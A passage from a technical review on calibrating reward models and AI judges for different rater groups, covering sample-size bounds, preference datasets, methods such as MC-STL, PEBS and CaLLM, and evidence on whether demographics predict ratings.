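Suppose a developer wants a calibration error of at most 0.05 inside a group that supplies 2% of the comparisons. These theorems weight errors by group size, so an error of 0.05 in this group counts as only 0.001. To guarantee 0.05 with these theorems, the developer has to set ε to 0.001, which makes ε⁻³ a billion.

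A billion is a rough figure. The lower bound is about three million, because its denominator includes the cube of log(1/ε), and the upper bound of Noarov and Roth is about 14 billion, because it has an extra logarithm. Both figures ignore constants. The lower bound also describes a worst case, a staircase with hidden bits, and nothing suggests that real preferences resemble it.

The billion comparisons also provide precision that the developer didn't want. If ε is 0.001, the error in a group with half the comparisons can be at most 0.002. The groups in the staircase proof come in complementary pairs (apart from one that contains everyone), so their average share is about half. The lower bound comes from requiring an error of at most about 0.002 in these large groups.

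A guarantee that adapts to the size of the group avoids this. For the algorithm of Noarov and colleagues, *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) states the bound as follows. Take any collection of events, such as "the rater is in group B and the prediction is between 0.30 and 0.35". If an event *E* occurs *n*(*E*) times, the total bias of the predictions on those occasions is at most of order

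$$\ln(N T) + \sqrt{\ln(N T)\; n(E)}$$

where *N* is the number of events and *T* the total number of comparisons. The average bias on an event therefore shrinks with the square root of that event's own count. With 20 levels of prediction and *n* comparisons from the group, the biases add up to about √(20/*n*) per comparison, which is 0.05 when *n* is 8,000. That would be 400,000 comparisons overall.

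The calculation again leaves out constants and logarithms, and it applies to predictions made while the comparisons are still arriving. The standard conversion to a finished model adds an error that doesn't shrink with the group's share, which raises the total to about 20 million comparisons. To get back to 400,000, the developer would need a conversion whose error does shrink with the group's share.

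| Aim for a 2% group | Comparisons from the group | Comparisons overall |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate one preference rate to within 0.05 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Calibration error of 0.05, adaptive online bound | 8,000 | 400,000 |
| Calibration error of 0.05, by setting ε to 0.001 | 20 million | 1 billion |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 20 because there are 20 levels of prediction, each of which needs about 400 comparisons.

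Two other guarantees adapt to group size but are hard to compare with these. One, from Haghtalab and colleagues, allows each group an error of ε times the square root of its share and needs about ε⁻⁴ samples. For the 2% group, ε must be about 0.007, which requires some 400 million comparisons. It also limits the error at each level of prediction separately, so the sum over 20 levels could be much larger than 0.05.

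Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, bound a group's average loss instead of its calibration. They compare the model with the best rule for that group from a fixed set *H*, and prove that its excess loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(|H||G|)}{n_g}}$$

where *n_g* is the number of examples from the group. Apart from the log|*G*|, this is the rate the developer would get by training on that group alone. An excess of 0.05 takes about 400 examples from the group, multiplied by the logarithm. But even if the best rule in *H* is exactly right, an excess squared error of 0.05 allows a typical gap of √0.05, or 0.22, between the predicted and true probabilities. Bringing that gap down to 0.05 requires an excess of 0.0025, and so 160,000 examples times the logarithm.

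All these results assume that the model's input determines each rater's group, so they don't apply when rater groups disagree and the model isn't given the rater's group.

### Why many groups cost little and small groups cost a lot

Suppose a developer estimates one rate in each of many groups and wants every estimate to be within *t* of the truth. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the chance that a given group's estimate is off by more than *t* to 2exp(−2*nt*²), where *n* is the number of comparisons from that group. The chance that at least one of |*G*| estimates is off by that much is at most |*G*| times as large. For a total failure chance of δ, each group therefore needs

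$$n = \frac{\ln(2|G|/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

The number of groups appears only inside the logarithm because each extra comparison cuts the chance of failure by a constant factor. A few more comparisons are therefore enough to cover many more groups. The argument holds whether or not the groups overlap. The table uses *t* = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, and the two longer lists of groups from the earlier example of 20 yes-or-no facts.

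| Number of groups | Comparisons needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 738 |
| 50 | 1,520 |
| 87,440 (up to four facts) | 3,014 |
| 3.5 billion (any number of facts) | 5,132 |

Hoeffding's inequality is more conservative than the usual standard-error formula, so a single group needs 738 comparisons here instead of 400. From the third row to the fourth, the number of groups grows by a factor of 40,000, but the number of comparisons needed from each group grows by a factor of only 1.7.

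The logarithm is similarly small in the multicalibration bound. With 3.5 billion groups, log|*G*| is 22, and the bound adds this to 1/ε. At ε = 0.001, 1/ε is 1,000, so including all the groups raises the requirement by about 2%. At ε = 0.05, 1/ε is 20, so including them roughly doubles the requirement.

But every group must supply that many comparisons, and longer lists consist mostly of narrower groups. When a developer intersects independent traits, their shares multiply. If three such traits each apply to 10% of raters, only 0.1% of raters have all three, and collecting 400 comparisons from them by random recruitment takes 400,000 overall. If the developer needs 400 comparisons from them on medical questions, and a tenth of the comparisons are medical, it takes four million. In the example of 20 facts, if each fact is true of half the comparisons, a group defined by four facts has a sixteenth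 of the data and a group defined by all 20 has about a millionth.

A developer can collect fewer comparisons overall by recruiting members of the group directly. Getting 400 comparisons from a 2% group takes 20,000 in total only if the recruiter doesn't know in advance who belongs to it. A model may also learn about a small group from other raters with similar preferences, but then the guarantee depends on how similar those preferences are.

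### What public datasets can support

Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons, which is large for a public dataset. A 2% group would supply about 4,700 of them, well above the 400 needed for one preference rate but below the 8,000 in the adaptive bound. By the same rough formula, 4,700 comparisons support a calibration error of about 0.06, and a group would need 3.4% of the data to reach 0.05. The bound that weights errors by group size is almost uninformative here, because ε is about 0.016 for the full dataset, which allows an error of 0.81 inside a 2% group.

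MultiPref is smaller, with 41,844 judgments. A 2% group would supply 837 of them, enough for a calibration error of about 0.11. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on a version of MultiPref in which about a quarter of the judgments are ties and don't count towards training.

Some larger collections don't help, because few of the preferences in them come from people. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) assembles 148,211 pairs from several open datasets, but 89% of the pairs in its final test set come from two versions of UltraFeedback. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4, so they contain no information about how groups of people differ.

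Checking a finished model also takes data, and estimates for small groups are noisy. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) measures calibration error over the range of predictions where the errors add up to the largest total. Chance makes this measure positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. If the predictions are close to 0.50, its average can reach about 0.8/√*n* for a group with *n* comparisons. That is 0.04 for 400 comparisons but 0.27 for nine, which is about as many as a 2% group would have had in Imai and colleagues' test.

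Guy and colleagues divide each group's error by its expected noise, then take the worst result over all groups. They found that the result became noisy without the division. Dividing also makes small groups count for less, though the reduction is smaller than when errors are weighted by group size. An error of 0.40 in a 2% group counts as about 0.06 on their measure, compared with 0.008 when weighted by the group's share. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) gives a guarantee that measured errors are close to true ones for a whole class of candidate models checked on the same data, but only for groups above a minimum size. The guarantee doesn't ensure that any model in the class has a low error.

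The main theorems for finished models also assume that every comparison is an independent draw from the population. Preference datasets violate this assumption because each person usually makes many comparisons. MultiPref has 227 annotators, who gave an average of 184 judgments each, so a 2% group would be four or five people. If one of them likes unusually short answers, that preference will affect many of that person's judgments, and collecting more from the same person won't average it out.

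A standard formula from survey statistics shows the size of the effect. If each of *J* people makes *k* comparisons, and any two choices by the same person have correlation ρ, the data are worth as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Jk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent comparisons. In the pool of groups A and B, the correlation between two choices by the same rater would be 0.19, because a cautious choice is evidence that the rater is in group A. Within a single group it should be lower, so suppose it is 0.05. Five people with 184 comparisons each then supply 920 comparisons that are worth about 91 independent ones. However many more they made, the total could never be worth more than 100.

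To match 400 independent comparisons at this correlation, the group would need about 22 people, or a tenth of MultiPref's annotators, making 184 comparisons each. If each person made one comparison, it would need 400 people. The correlation will vary with the subject and will probably be lower when the comparisons have little in common. Still, a developer with a fixed budget will usually learn more about a group by adding people than by asking the same people for more comparisons.

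The same problem affects tests of how much data is enough. When *ResponseRank* trains on a fraction of MultiPref, it adds the data one annotator at a time, because picking comparisons at random could leave some annotators with only one or two. Prompts also repeat, with MultiPref's 10,461 pairs sharing 5,323 prompts. If comparisons on the same prompt appear in both the training and test data, a model can look more accurate than it would be on new prompts. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* removed 2,245 of its 24,806 final test pairs for this reason. For a guarantee about rater groups, the developer should also split the data by person, so that the test measures how well the model predicts the preferences of group members it has never seen.

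## Has calibration by group been tried on preference data, and did it work?

Three papers from 2026 come close to a direct test, and all three report better calibration. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, gave a reward model the group as an input. Raj rescaled a reward model's scores separately for each rater. Only *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) used an algorithm designed to meet the multicalibration conditions. It tested the algorithm on an AI judge, and its groups were context groups, such as pairs in which one answer is longer.

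### A reward model that knows the group

Parappan and Henao call their method MC-STL, for MultiCalibrated Subjective Task Learner. It turns a text into a vector, adds a learned vector for each group the annotation belongs to, and passes the sum through a neural network that outputs a score. The network has to be non-linear for the group vectors to affect comparisons, because in a linear network they would add the same amount to both answers' scores and cancel out in the Bradley–Terry formula.

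MC-STL can form groups in three ways. When annotations include written explanations, it can cluster the explanations by meaning, and a psychologist picks the number of clusters by checking that their summaries don't repeat each other. It can also sort annotations by values from an established list, such as the ten in Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which include security, tradition and self-direction. Or it can group annotators by recorded traits such as age, gender and region.

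Only one of the test datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, contains comparisons of AI answers. It has about 169,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Parappan and Henao used seven value categories from an earlier audit of the dataset: information seeking, wisdom and knowledge, well-being and peace, justice and rights, duty and accountability, civility and tolerance, and empathy and helpfulness.

Two other datasets record the annotators' traits, but their annotators rated one text at a time. In DICES-990, 60 raters judged each of 990 chatbot conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure. In D3CODE, 4,309 people from eight regions of the world rated about 4,500 social media posts for offensiveness. The table compares MC-STL with the same network without group vectors. The ranking measure is pair accuracy for HH-RLHF and AUC for the others. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores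 higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| | HH-RLHF | DICES-990 | D3CODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, MC-STL | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Ranking, no groups | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Calibration slope, MC-STL | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.15 |
| Calibration slope, no groups | 0.94 ± 0.55 | 0.95 ± 0.07 | 0.72 ± 0.14 |
| Minority score, MC-STL | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Minority score, no groups | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

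To get a calibration slope, Parappan and Henao sort a group's predictions into ten equal bins, plot the observed rate in each bin against the average prediction, and fit a straight line. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too cautious. The figures after ± are standard deviations across groups. On HH-RLHF, the baseline's slopes average 0.94, but their standard deviation is 0.55, so the slopes for individual categories are often far from 1. With MC-STL, nearly all the slopes are close to 1, which is the paper's best result in support of calibration by group.

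Predictions can be wrong even when the fitted line is good. Suppose a model predicts 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 equally often, and the observed rates are 0.30, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90. The fitted line has a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of 0, but every prediction is off by 0.10. Multicalibration would require each of the four predictions to match its observed rate.

### Is MC-STL multicalibrated?

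The name promises more than the training method enforces. For single texts, MC-STL minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{CE}(y_{ij},\hat p_{ij}) \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}(P_k\,\|\,Q_k) \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_k \|v_k\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss (cross-entropy) on annotation *j* of text *i*. The middle term is meant to produce calibration. It compares *P_k*, the rate of positive labels in group *k*, with *Q_k*, a rate derived from the predictions, and α_k gives more weight to groups whose labels differ more from the overall pattern. The last term keeps the group vectors *v_k* small.

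*Q_k* is approximately the share of the group's predictions that lie above the group's true rate, not the average prediction. If 30% of a group's labels are positive, the term is zero when 30% of the predictions exceed 0.30. A model could predict 0.90 for 30% of the cases and 0.29 for the rest, and the term would be zero even though the average prediction is 0.47. The term therefore doesn't guarantee multiaccuracy, let alone multicalibration. But cross-entropy rewards correct probabilities, so a model that receives group membership as an input may still end up well calibrated.

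In the version for comparisons, Parappan and Henao leave the calibration term out. The loss consists of the Bradley–Terry loss and the penalty on the group vectors, and the predicted probability is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, k) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,y')}{t_k}\right)$$

where *r_k* is the score given group *k*, and *t_k* is a learned temperature that stretches or compresses that group's score differences. A separate temperature for each group is well suited to getting the slopes right, since it makes all of a group's predictions more or less extreme together. It may account for much of the improvement on HH-RLHF, but the paper has no test with the temperatures removed.

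The gain in pair accuracy from 0.60 to 0.64 reflects the value of knowing the annotator's group rather than the effect of calibration, because the baseline never receives the group. On DICES-990, Parappan and Henao also tried an earlier method that gives the model a written profile of the annotator. Its AUC was only 0.63 and its calibration slope was 2.47, so information about the annotator doesn't guarantee calibration. But that method uses a different text encoder, which could also explain its worse results.

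MC-STL needs the group at test time too, and in some of the experiments the group contains a hint about the answer. The ValuePrism dataset has 218,000 annotations that support or oppose an action, or fall in between, each with a written rationale. MC-STL assigns each test case to the cluster closest to the rationale that accompanies the label it must predict. A rationale about the duty to protect life, for example, makes some labels much more likely than others. On the part of ValuePrism about duties, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.76, and some of that rise may come from the hint.

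The HH-RLHF categories come from an audit of the values embedded in the data, so they appear to be context groups, which describe the texts rather than the people who chose between them. If a category reflects the chosen answer more than the rejected one, it also partly reveals which answer was chosen. A developer scoring new answers has no chosen answer yet and would have to assign the category some other way.

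### When better calibration lowers the minority score

The minority score covers only annotations that disagreed with the majority for the same text. With two possible labels, it is the average probability the model gave to the dissenter's label. With three, the model also gets partial credit for a nearby label. On D3CODE, MC-STL gave dissenters' labels an average probability of 0.26, compared with 0.31 for the model without groups.

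Knowing the group raises this score in the running example. The majority chose the cautious answer, and the dissenters are 160 members of group A and 140 of group B. A pooled model gives each of their 300 choices a probability of 0.30. A group-aware model gives 0.20 to each choice from A and 0.70 to each from B, for an average of 0.43. The gain comes entirely from group B, where most people dissented. If every group had the same majority, calibrating by group would bring no such gain.

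The fall on D3CODE therefore suggests that most of the disagreement there is within the recorded groups. Parappan and Henao give a similar explanation. They used only gender, age and region for D3CODE, and point out that a group such as "Asian" can contain several contrasting cultures. During training, the minority score fell gradually as calibration to these broad groups improved.

The score is also flawed because it rewards hedging. A model that gives every label a probability of 0.50 scores 0.50 on D3CODE, well above both models in the table. The HH-RLHF figures also deserve little weight because only 74 cases in that dataset had conflicting annotations for the same pair.

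### One line per rater

Raj's method, PEBS, adjusts the scale of the scores for each person instead of each group. It uses the straight lines that Raj fitted to each PRISM participant's ratings, with *r* for the reward model's score and *j* for the person:

$$\text{rating}_j = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j + \text{noise}$$

PEBS pulls each person's estimated slope towards the average slope $\bar\alpha$:

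$$\tilde\alpha_j = \omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\bar\alpha, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes between people, and *V_j* is the sampling variance of person *j*'s estimate. *V_j* falls as the person gives more ratings. PEBS treats the intercepts the same way. With the variances Raj reports for PRISM, the estimated intercept of someone with six ratings keeps about 56% of its distance from the average, and that of someone with 144 ratings keeps about 97%.

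Raj measured the typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting held-out ratings by 1,394 PRISM participants:

| Method | Typical error, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduces error by 8.58% compared with fitting one line to all annotators. The reduction was 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations, and 9.66% on PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful 150 prompts were.

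Most of the gain on PRISM comes from the intercepts. Adjusting them alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. An intercept adds the same amount to both answers in a pair, so it doesn't change the prediction of which one the person prefers. The average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out comparisons, which is more relevant, fell by 5.7%. The median change was near zero, because a small share of participants accounted for the gain. On MultiPref, whose annotators judge pairs of answers on a five-point scale, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.47%.

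Raj reports that PEBS improved predictions for 71.9% of raters but made them worse for 28.1%. With about three ratings per person, it did worse than a single line fitted to all raters, and it needed five to do better. PEBS moves estimates furthest towards the average for people with few ratings, so Raj recommends a separate audit for minority raters where unusual preferences matter.

PEBS failed badly with some base models. Its error was 171% higher than the baseline's with Llama-3-8B and 110% higher with Yi-1.5-34B, but 42% lower with Phi-3-medium. In both failures, the reward model's scores were bunched tightly together, which left little variation for fitting a line. These tests provide little evidence about people, because they used HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't identify its annotators, and Raj treated its five rating scales, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five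 raters. With real raters, on PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error for all three base models tested.

### Why rescaling leaves wrong rankings alone

Pair accuracy on PRISM was 0.6834 with one line for everyone and 0.6834 with PEBS. Raj proves that this had to happen if every slope is positive. If answer *y* has a higher score than *y′*, then multiplying both scores by a positive number and adding a constant to both leaves *y* ahead. The order of any list of answers stays the same, and so does the winner in best-of-*N* sampling. The argument doesn't depend on straight lines, and it works for any function that always increases with the score. (The one negative slope on PRISM made no difference to pair accuracy.)

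In the running example, the pooled model scores the cautious answer 0.85 points higher, which implies a 0.70 probability that a rater prefers it. Multiplying group A's scores by 1.64 raises this to 0.80, the group's true rate. Group B's true rate is 0.30, but no positive multiplier can bring the prediction below 0.50. Rescaling can cut group B's calibration error from 0.40 to just over 0.20, but the model will still rank the wrong answer first for that group. This kind of calibration corrects the model's confidence about each rater but can't correct a ranking the rater disagrees with. The patching algorithm could fix group B because it replaced 0.70 with 0.30 directly.

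MC-STL's temperatures, if positive, also can't change which answer scores higher, but its group vectors can because they enter before the non-linear network. That would explain how MC-STL could raise pair accuracy on HH-RLHF when PEBS couldn't on PRISM.

Raj did improve the rankings indirectly, by using the corrected scores to relabel the training comparisons and then training a new policy on the relabeled data. Pair accuracy for people absent from the training data rose by 12.90 percentage points with a Mistral model, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.81 points in a single run with Llama-3-8B. The proof doesn't apply to this method because training on the new labels produces a different model.

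### Multicalibrating an AI judge

The experiment in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, from October 2026, is closer to the patching algorithm. It studies a language model judge that reads two answers and gives a probability that a person would prefer the first. Such judges are known to sometimes favour the answer in a particular position, the longer answer, or an answer from their own model family. Each of these biases is a calibration failure in a context group. If a judge gives the longer answer an average probability of 0.80 and people choose it 65% of the time, its predictions for that group are 0.15 too high on average.

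The method, CaLLM, leaves the judge unchanged and learns a correction from comparisons with known human choices. It uses the judge's probability and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. In tests on five datasets, it reduced the judge's error by a median of 64% for position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for model-family bias. The best figures for rival methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM also did better than methods that apply one correction to all comparisons in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

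No one had to specify the groups to get these results. When the researchers added position, length and family as explicit inputs, the remaining error for length fell by another 32% on average. The paper proves that CaLLM can protect an unnamed group if the numerical summary captures either membership in the group or the pattern of the judge's errors within it. This guarantee is weaker for rarer groups.

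The size of the dataset mattered, as the theory of sample complexity would suggest. This table gives the error that remained for position, without explicit group inputs:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 2.8% |
| Arena (users' votes) | 53,800 | 3.7% |
| PPE (users' votes, several languages) | 10,200 | 5.4% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6.9% |
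| MT-Bench | 709 | 13.4% |

Part of this trend is due to chance, which inflates the error measure in small samples.

Unlike PEBS, CaLLM also improved accuracy, by 4.6 percentage points on average. On PKU, the judge agreed with the human choice 63% of the time before the correction and 69% after it. To see how this can happen, suppose the correction moves a set of predictions from 0.45 to 0.60, so the judge now picks the first answer. If 0.60 is right on average for those cases, the new verdict agrees with people 60% of the time and the old one did so 40% of the time. The gain is 0.20, which is |2 × 0.60 − 1|. With *f*₀ for the original judge and *f*\* for the corrected one, the general result is

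$$\mathrm{Acc}(f^*)-\mathrm{Acc}(f_0)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|2f^*(x)-1|\;\mathbf{1}\{\text{verdict changed}\}\,\big]-\zeta$$

where ζ grows with the calibration error that the algorithm tolerates. The collection of groups must include "the original judge chose the first answer" and "the original judge chose the second". Otherwise, the cases with changed verdicts could be miscalibrated while others with the same prediction cancel the error.

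This is good evidence that multicalibration can improve both the probabilities and the rankings on preference data, but it doesn't extend to disagreements between raters. CaLLM is group-blind, so it gives one probability for a pair even when groups A and B judge that pair differently. According to the paper, the method also inherits any limitations of the human choices it learns from, and groups absent from those choices may get no protection.

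### When the extra step is worth it

The first applications of multicalibration to language models dealt with whether answers were true, rather than which answers people preferred. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) estimated the probability that a model's answer was correct. They formed groups by clustering similar questions or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it was about mathematics.

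They found that the original patching algorithm overfitted. A slice defined by one group and one narrow band of predictions may contain very few examples, so a patch can fit noise. Their version patches larger slices, such as all of a group's predictions below 0.60, and stops when error on separate validation data no longer falls. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the original algorithm reduced mean squared error from 0.305 to 0.252, and theirs reduced it to 0.225. But a simple rescaling that ignored groups reached 0.228, so most of the improvement didn't depend on groups.

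In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular datasets about subjects such as income, credit and medical care, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset. Models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be well calibrated in each group too. For a simple neural network on a medical survey, the original patching algorithm raised the worst group's calibration error from 0.086 to 0.104 and lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%.

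One drawback of calibrating by group is that it needs examples the model wasn't trained on. A neural network can fit its training examples so closely that it makes no errors on them to correct, so Hansen and colleagues held some examples back for calibration, which left fewer for training the model.

Multicalibration helped more with images and text, where the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, at best from 0.07 to 0.02. But a simpler method sometimes did as well or better. For a language model that detected toxic comments, the patching algorithm lowered the worst group's error from 0.060 to 0.043. Isotonic regression, which ignores groups and fits a single non-decreasing curve to everyone's predictions, lowered it to 0.032. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites this finding and attributes part of the difficulty to the way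 the algorithms round predictions to a fixed set of values at every step.

A newer algorithm, *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), deals with several of these problems. It trains decision trees to correct a model's predictions and includes the current prediction among the inputs. A tree can then isolate a group such as "older women with a prediction between 0.60 and 0.70" without anyone listing that group. Each round trains new trees on the updated predictions, and the algorithm stops when the error on validation data rises. On 11 public datasets, it reduced the multicalibration error for named groups by 54% on average, compared with 36% for the original algorithm and 16% for isotonic regression. CaLLM uses MCGrad for its corrections.

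Meta has deployed MCGrad, a multicalibration method, on hundreds of models that together make more than a million predictions a second. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard method that rescales predictions without using groups, on 24 of 27 models. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, Tax and colleagues found that it reduced expected calibration error for 86% of them. These results show that multicalibration is practical at scale, but the models predict yes-or-no outcomes for Meta's services rather than human preferences.

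Hansen and colleagues' finding that ordinary training is often enough doesn't carry over to rater groups either. They mostly defined their groups by features in the data, such as race, age and education. MCGrad's trees can also split only on the features they receive, and Detommaso and colleagues require the developer to be able to identify a case's groups when the model makes its prediction. Pooled preference data usually lacks this information about raters, and a better patching algorithm can't supply it.

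## Which groups should the guarantee cover, and what if nobody records them?

Multicalibration covers only the groups on the developer's list. In the example of 400 raters, separate audits by sex and by age missed the error for older women. The choice of groups also determines what the developer has to ask raters about themselves.

| Groups | What they capture | What the developer must record | What they miss |
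|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic, such as women over 65 | Differences that follow age, sex, ethnicity or country | A few facts about each rater | Disagreement among people with the same traits |
| Stated values, such as people who put tradition first | Differences in outlook among people with the same demographics | A long questionnaire, or written reasons for each choice | Tastes that nobody asked about, and choices that contradict a stated value |
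| Context, such as medical questions | Errors linked to the subject or form of the answers | Nothing about the rater | All disagreement between raters |
| Single raters | One person's pattern of choices | A rater number, and many comparisons per person | Everyone who has never rated an answer |

Recording raters' values can take many questions. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people judge harmful prompts, used psychological questionnaires totalling 58 questions per rater. Treating each rater as a separate group requires many comparisons per person. Estimating one preference rate takes about 400, and the average MultiPref annotator made fewer than half that many. Even one person is not a uniform group. Gârbacea points out that someone may want different answers when exploring a topic than when making a critical decision.

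Demographic groups are easy to record and to explain to the public. Whether the guarantee should cover them depends on how well they predict people's choices, and researchers have reported conflicting results on that.

### Do demographics predict ratings?

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) used five datasets in which Americans rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating, using the same kind of output layer as a reward model. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a number identifying the rater, or both.

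For raters in the training data, the four traits improved the model's predictions of how they would rate new texts on every task. The rater's ID number improved the predictions much more, and adding the traits to it brought no further gain. For raters who were not in the training data, the traits made almost no difference. If the model had learned how older women tend to rate, the traits should have improved its predictions for new older women too.

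The gains from the traits were mainly for raters with a unique combination of traits. Raters with common combinations saw no consistent improvement. The model apparently used the unique combinations to identify individual raters and learn their habits.

Other studies do find demographic effects. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed eight datasets of safety ratings with a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual raters and between items. Adding demographics improved the fit significantly in six of the eight and reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 5.25% on average. Adding cultural zones, which group the raters' countries, reduced that variation by 5.08%. In six datasets, the zones improved predictions even when the model already included demographics.

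*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) estimates that, for one set of tweets, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White ones. At that ratio, if 30% of White annotators called a tweet sexist, about 70% of Black annotators would. But differences between the tweets explained far more of the variation in labels than the annotators' demographics did.

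Other effects may be artefacts. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, one of the datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues used. An earlier analysis had found effects of rater traits but had not accounted for some individuals being stricter than others, so a few strict people who shared a trait could make their whole group look strict. When Maurer and colleagues accounted for this, no trait had a clear effect by itself, either in POPQUORN or in a second dataset, on hate speech. Their method shrinks weak effects towards zero, so it may have missed small ones.

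### Why a small effect can still matter

Much of this conflict disappears once we separate predicting one person's ratings from predicting a group's. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on three datasets of offensiveness and safety ratings. Giving the models a rater's demographics hardly changed how accurately they predicted individual ratings, and slightly lowered accuracy in models trained for the task. But in the trained models, it reduced the squared error in the predicted share of each group that found a text offensive from 0.198 to about 0.18. For the share of all raters, the error fell from 0.120 to 0.075 when the model also reasoned about how the text might strike someone with those traits.

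Some of that gain may have little to do with groups. A model without rater information gets the same input for every rater, so it tends to give the same yes-or-no answer each time, and the average of those answers cannot match the split among raters who disagree. Demographic information also improved the models' estimates of how people in general would react, which should not depend on who the rater is.

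Wang and colleagues found that no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation among ratings of the same text. That sounds negligible, but suppose 30% of raters find a text offensive and a trait splits them into two equal groups, with rates of 0.30 + *g* and 0.30 − *g*. The share of variation that the trait explains is

$$\frac{g^2}{0.30 \times 0.70}$$

A share of 6.2% makes *g* equal to 0.11, so the rates at which the two groups find the text offensive are 0.41 and 0.19. Most people in both groups find it inoffensive, so knowing a rater's group never changes the best guess, and individual accuracy stays at 70%. But a group-blind prediction of 0.30 is wrong by 0.11 for each group. If the trait instead marks out a 10% minority, with the same 6.2% share, the prediction can be wrong by 0.34 for that minority.

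Demographics can therefore be worth auditing even when they barely help predict one person's choice. The 6.2% is also a maximum, from D3CODE, whose raters live in eight regions of the world. The maximums in the other two datasets were 1.7% and 2.6%, which would mean errors of 0.06 and 0.07 in the example with equal groups.

The effects also vary with the task. Orlikowski and colleagues note that the effects seem strongest when the text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic content. All these studies asked people to rate texts, often hateful ones, rather than to choose between two AI answers. There is less evidence on AI answers, and the effects look smaller. On PRISM, Raj found that only gender was detectably linked to how generously people rated, and it explained 1.8% of the variance.

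A trait may affect how people rate only some texts, so an audit of the trait alone can miss the effect. In POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues found that hateful words raised older people's offensiveness ratings more than younger people's. In *PluriHarms*, features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings, while the raters' traits explained 2.3%. Race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each changed how much weight raters gave to a risk to children.

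Allowing the traits to interact raised their share from 2.3% to 6.9%, but the higher figure is less reliable because the model used 24 predictors for the study's 100 raters. Even 24 irrelevant predictors would explain about a quarter of the differences between the raters' average ratings by chance.

Like the health and money example, these results support putting on the list combinations of traits and contexts, such as "older raters on posts with hateful words", even though they need more data.

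### People who are not in the pool

A group can be on the list and still get no protection, because an audit compares the model's predictions with choices made by the group's members. If the pool contains no members of the group, the audit cannot check the predictions for it. Giving the group more weight does not help, since any weight multiplied by zero comparisons is zero. The same problem affects older Kenyans if the pool includes older people and Kenyans but nobody who is both.

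Saakyan and colleagues estimated how much this matters for safety. They sorted raters' countries into four quadrants by the two scales of values that Zhang and colleagues used, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. They then looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. If that quadrant's raters were left out, the item would go into the dataset as safe.

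In most of the datasets they could test, about 10% of items fit this description. In D3CODE, 289 of 4,453 posts were offensive only to raters from countries with traditional and survival values. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to a post attacking the Roman Catholic Church, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Some of the 10% probably arose by chance, because a quadrant needed only three ratings to count. With a stricter threshold, the figure fell to about 3%.

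Developers usually can't check for such gaps. Saakyan and colleagues screened 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that reported both demographics and geographical background. In one of them, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone.

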